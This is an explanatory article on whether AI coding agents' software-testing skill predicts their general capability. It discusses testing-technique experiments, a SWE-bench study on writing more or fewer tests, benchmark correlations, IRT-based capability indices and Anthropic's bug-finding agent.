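Reading the agents' logs changed the interpretation of some scores. A popular testing skill scored almost as well as no advice. But the seven agents that never opened it all succeeded, as did nine that opened it late. Those that followed it more closely did worse than average. Luu spent a couple of minutes writing a skill with instructions to look for likely mistakes and choose test inputs that would expose them. It scored highest, though agents ignored much of it.

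Luu admits that he favours randomised testing, which could have influenced what he counted as a good test. He also ran each prompt 40 times on IMAP, a protocol for reading email, with similar results.

### Luu's second experiment: GPT-6 Astra

In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu repeated the Zstd task with the newer model. At medium effort, Astra passed every hidden test in more than 99% of runs, at about $1 per run. It also used the techniques better. When Luu asked for fuzzing, its agents generated structured inputs that reached different parts of the program and found nontrivial bugs.

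But Luu couldn't tell whether better testing had improved the programs. Almost every prompt led to a correct program almost every time, so a good technique could hardly have raised the success rate.

Luu therefore moved to harder tasks. IMAP had been too difficult for Sol, but Astra could sometimes complete it. He ran each prompt 80 times, and the prompt without testing advice again did well. Some techniques produced somewhat more correct programs but cost more.

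The hardest task was building a version of Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. Luu ran each prompt only 25 times because the whole experiment cost about $90,000 at list prices. Agents worked on the program over about 14 turns on average. No prompt produced a fully correct program, so he compared the share of tests the programs passed.

This time, many of the techniques did better than no advice. Property-based testing libraries led to useful tests, and differential testing seemed to make agents think more carefully about what the program should do. Test-driven development did poorly again. Luu had expected techniques that check general properties to do better on hidden tests than on visible ones, and the results partly matched this. However, agents he told to use Rust's built-in test framework also wrote many small tests but did not show the weakness he expected.

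Luu gives several reasons for caution. The 25 runs without advice may have been unlucky, in which case the techniques only look helpful. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change results a lot, and he used just one wording for each technique. The ranking could change with more turns, and Pandoc is only one program. He estimates that a proper answer would take at least 100 times as many runs, which would cost about $9 million at the same prices.

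The two experiments fit the idea that testing skill and general coding skill improve together. Astra built Zstd more reliably than Sol and tested it better. It also did better than Sol at both in TestSuiteBench. But the two models come from the same company, and Luu judged testing quality by reading what the agents did rather than scoring it separately.

### Asking agents to write more or fewer tests

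Another way to study the link is to change how much an agent tests and see whether it solves more tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this on SWE-bench Verified, starting with published runs of six models in mini-SWE-agent. The usual mini-SWE-agent prompt includes one sentence recommending that agents test edge cases.

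The models differed widely in how often they created new test files. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and created test files in only 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created them in 97.6%. Many of these files served more to show the agent values than to test the code. In tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 lines that print a value and only five assertions.

Chen and colleagues then reran four models with a changed prompt, telling two to write at least one new test file per task and the other two not to write any. The table shows how many of the 500 tasks each model solved with the original and the changed prompt.

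| Model | Changed prompt | Tasks where the agent started or stopped writing test files as told | Solved, original | Solved, changed | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No new tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 | −49.0% |
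| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | No new tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of solved tasks was statistically significant. Three models used clearly more or fewer tokens, but Gemini's difference was small enough to be due to chance.

These results do not show that testing has no value. Both models that wrote fewer tests also solved fewer tasks. Across the two models, 113 tasks went from solved to unsolved and 91 went from unsolved to solved. That difference could be due to chance, but the interval for Kimi includes a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points, or 32 tasks. Chen and colleagues say they have not shown that the two prompts are equally effective. Some developers may accept a small loss in order to halve the number of input tokens, but those working on a payment system probably would not.

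Even without writing new test files, the agents could run the project's existing tests or try out a few lines of code on the command line. The experiment therefore measured the value of adding the kind of test files these models wrote. If an agent writes poor tests, asking for more of them is unlikely to help much, as Luu also found with Sol.

SWE-bench Verified may also fail to reward good testing. An agent might write a test, discover that its repair breaks when a value is missing, and correct the repair. If the hidden tests don't cover missing values, as in the seaborn task, the agent's score does not change. The benchmark also does not measure whether a new test would catch a mistake in a later version of the program.

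Another limitation is that each model attempted each task only once per prompt. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks with both prompts, but 27 tasks went from unsolved to solved and 27 went the other way. Some of these changes would probably have happened if the researchers had run the original prompt twice. Some runs also used different versions of the harness.

For the company in the example, the most useful finding is that the amount of testing is a poor guide to coding ability. GPT-5.2 wrote hardly any test files but solved more tasks than Kimi. The study didn't score test quality, so it can't show whether models that test well also code well.

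### Comparing testing scores with coding scores

Comparing several models on both abilities gives more direct evidence. The table combines the models' TestSuiteBench results with their SWE-bench Verified scores from Vals AI. Vals AI had archived SWE-bench Verified without a score for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Mutation score, TestSuiteBench | Reference tests passed by its own programs, TestSuiteBench | SWE-bench Verified |
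|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 92.7% | no score |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 86.9% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 66.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 65.4% | 93.0% |

Within TestSuiteBench, models that wrote stronger test suites also tended to build better programs, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the six models. The correlation between test suite strength and SWE-bench Verified scores is much lower, about 0.24 across five models. Gemini 3.8 Flash killed as many mutants as Sol but solved 16 percentage points fewer SWE-bench tasks. Luna solved 93.0% of those tasks but wrote the weakest test suites.

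With so few models, neither correlation is reliable. The high correlation may partly be due to each model writing its program and its test suite from the same specification, since a model that reads long specifications carefully would do well at both. The low correlation may partly be due to SWE-bench Verified, where leaked answers and scores near the maximum can hide real differences in ability. Different harnesses and settings could also have affected it.

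This evidence supports a limited version of the premise. A large gain in testing probably comes with some gain in related programming work, but it doesn't predict the score on a particular coding benchmark. The evidence also doesn't cover less closely related abilities, such as writing or mathematics.

Testing may not be a single ability. GPT-6 Astra came first in VerifierBench's common harness but scored well below Claude Opus 5 on Scale Labs' test-writing tasks. Google's fuzzer Fuzzilli finds about as many actionable vulnerabilities as the AI system BigSleep but can't do anything else. A system can therefore get good results at one kind of testing without having general ability. Such results are evidence of general ability only for systems that could have done well at other tasks too.

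### Combining many benchmarks into one number

Researchers who want to measure general capability usually combine many benchmarks. Averaging the scores isn't enough, because different models have taken different tests, and some tests are much harder than others. Item-response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who took different exams, solves this by estimating each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty together.

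The simplest version is the Rasch model. It gives each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty z, and predicts:

- Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − z)).

If a system's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. Stanford AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified* page fits this model to the results of 134 systems on the benchmark's 500 tasks. On results not used for fitting, the model gave a success a higher predicted chance than a failure about 94% of the time. A single ability score therefore captures much of the variation in which systems can repair which bugs. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve because the systems and tasks vary widely. The result also doesn't show that the same score would predict how well a system tests software.

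Epoch AI applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original method, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is:

- Predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places all other models relative to these two.

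The formula shows why it is hard to measure improvement with a saturated benchmark. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 145 to 150 on the index should raise its ARC-AGI score from 48% to 72%, while one that improves from 165 to 170 should go only from about 98.4% to 99.4%, a difference that a few mislabelled puzzles could hide.

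Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, and going by their names, none measures writing tests or reporting bugs. The closest are probably two security benchmarks, Cybench and ExploitBench. SWE-bench Verified is also on the list, although Epoch labels it "Flawed" on its own page. Testing scores are therefore not part of the ECI, and if a model became much better at testing and at nothing else, its ECI score would hardly change. This makes a rise in the ECI weak evidence that a model has become better at testing.

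METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon. It combines tasks in three steps:

1. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person.
2. It runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
3. It reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

A horizon of two hours means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The curve has much the same shape as the Rasch model's, but it uses human working time instead of estimated difficulty. The horizon is one number for a mixture of tasks, so it doesn't measure testing separately. METR's time horizons are also one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, so agreement between the two measures isn't fully independent confirmation.

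These combined measures reduce the influence of any single flawed benchmark but don't remove it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only their best scores or train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch runs some evaluations itself and uses independent leaderboards, which helps with selective publication but not with many developers training their models for the same benchmarks.

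According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, and outsiders can't check whether any of those benchmarks involve software testing.

Researchers could check whether testing belongs with the other abilities the index measures by adding a benchmark such as TestSuiteBench to it. They would estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope from some models' scores, then predict the scores of the rest. If the predictions were accurate, testing scores would be reasonable evidence of general capability; if not, testing would need its own measure. Six models are too few for this, so someone would first have to run the benchmark on many more.

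### Anthropic's bug finding in Python packages

AI companies publicise bugs that their models find, and readers may take these discoveries as a sign of general progress. For example, three researchers at Anthropic and one at Northeastern University built a property-based testing agent for Python packages. On Anthropic's website, Maaz and colleagues report that the agent can efficiently identify bugs in large software projects, including the widely used packages NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. They present this as a result about finding bugs and don't claim a general advance. To infer a general advance from this result, a reader would need all four premises.

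The results reflect the agent's testing skill to a fair extent, since reviewers judged just over half of a sample of its reports to be valid. But people checked the bugs before reporting them to maintainers, so the list of fixed bugs also reflects the skill of the people who checked them.

The premise about the source of the gain can't be checked, because the main run used only one model, Claude Opus 4.1, in one harness. The run showed what that combination could do at the time, but not how much it improved on an earlier model. Part of its success may come from Maaz and colleagues' method, in which the testing tool, rather than the model, searches for inputs that break a rule.

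Later work doesn't provide a common scale. Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with the newer Claude Opus 5, but on different programs and with much stricter filtering, so their results don't show how much the model had improved.

Finding a rule that a Python function breaks requires reading code, understanding documentation and some logical reasoning, all of which are useful in other programming work. It doesn't require an agent to find its way around an unfamiliar application or notice that a screen looks wrong, so even a large improvement in scores would mainly be evidence about work with code.

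Anthropic could test the broader claim by running an older and a newer Claude model on the same packages, with the same harness, prompts and budget. It could count only bugs that nobody had reported before either model's training data ended, and have reviewers judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them. Running both models on unrelated tasks would show whether a gain in bug finding came with a gain elsewhere. The newer model could still be better at both by coincidence, so the comparison would need several generations of models, preferably from more than one company.
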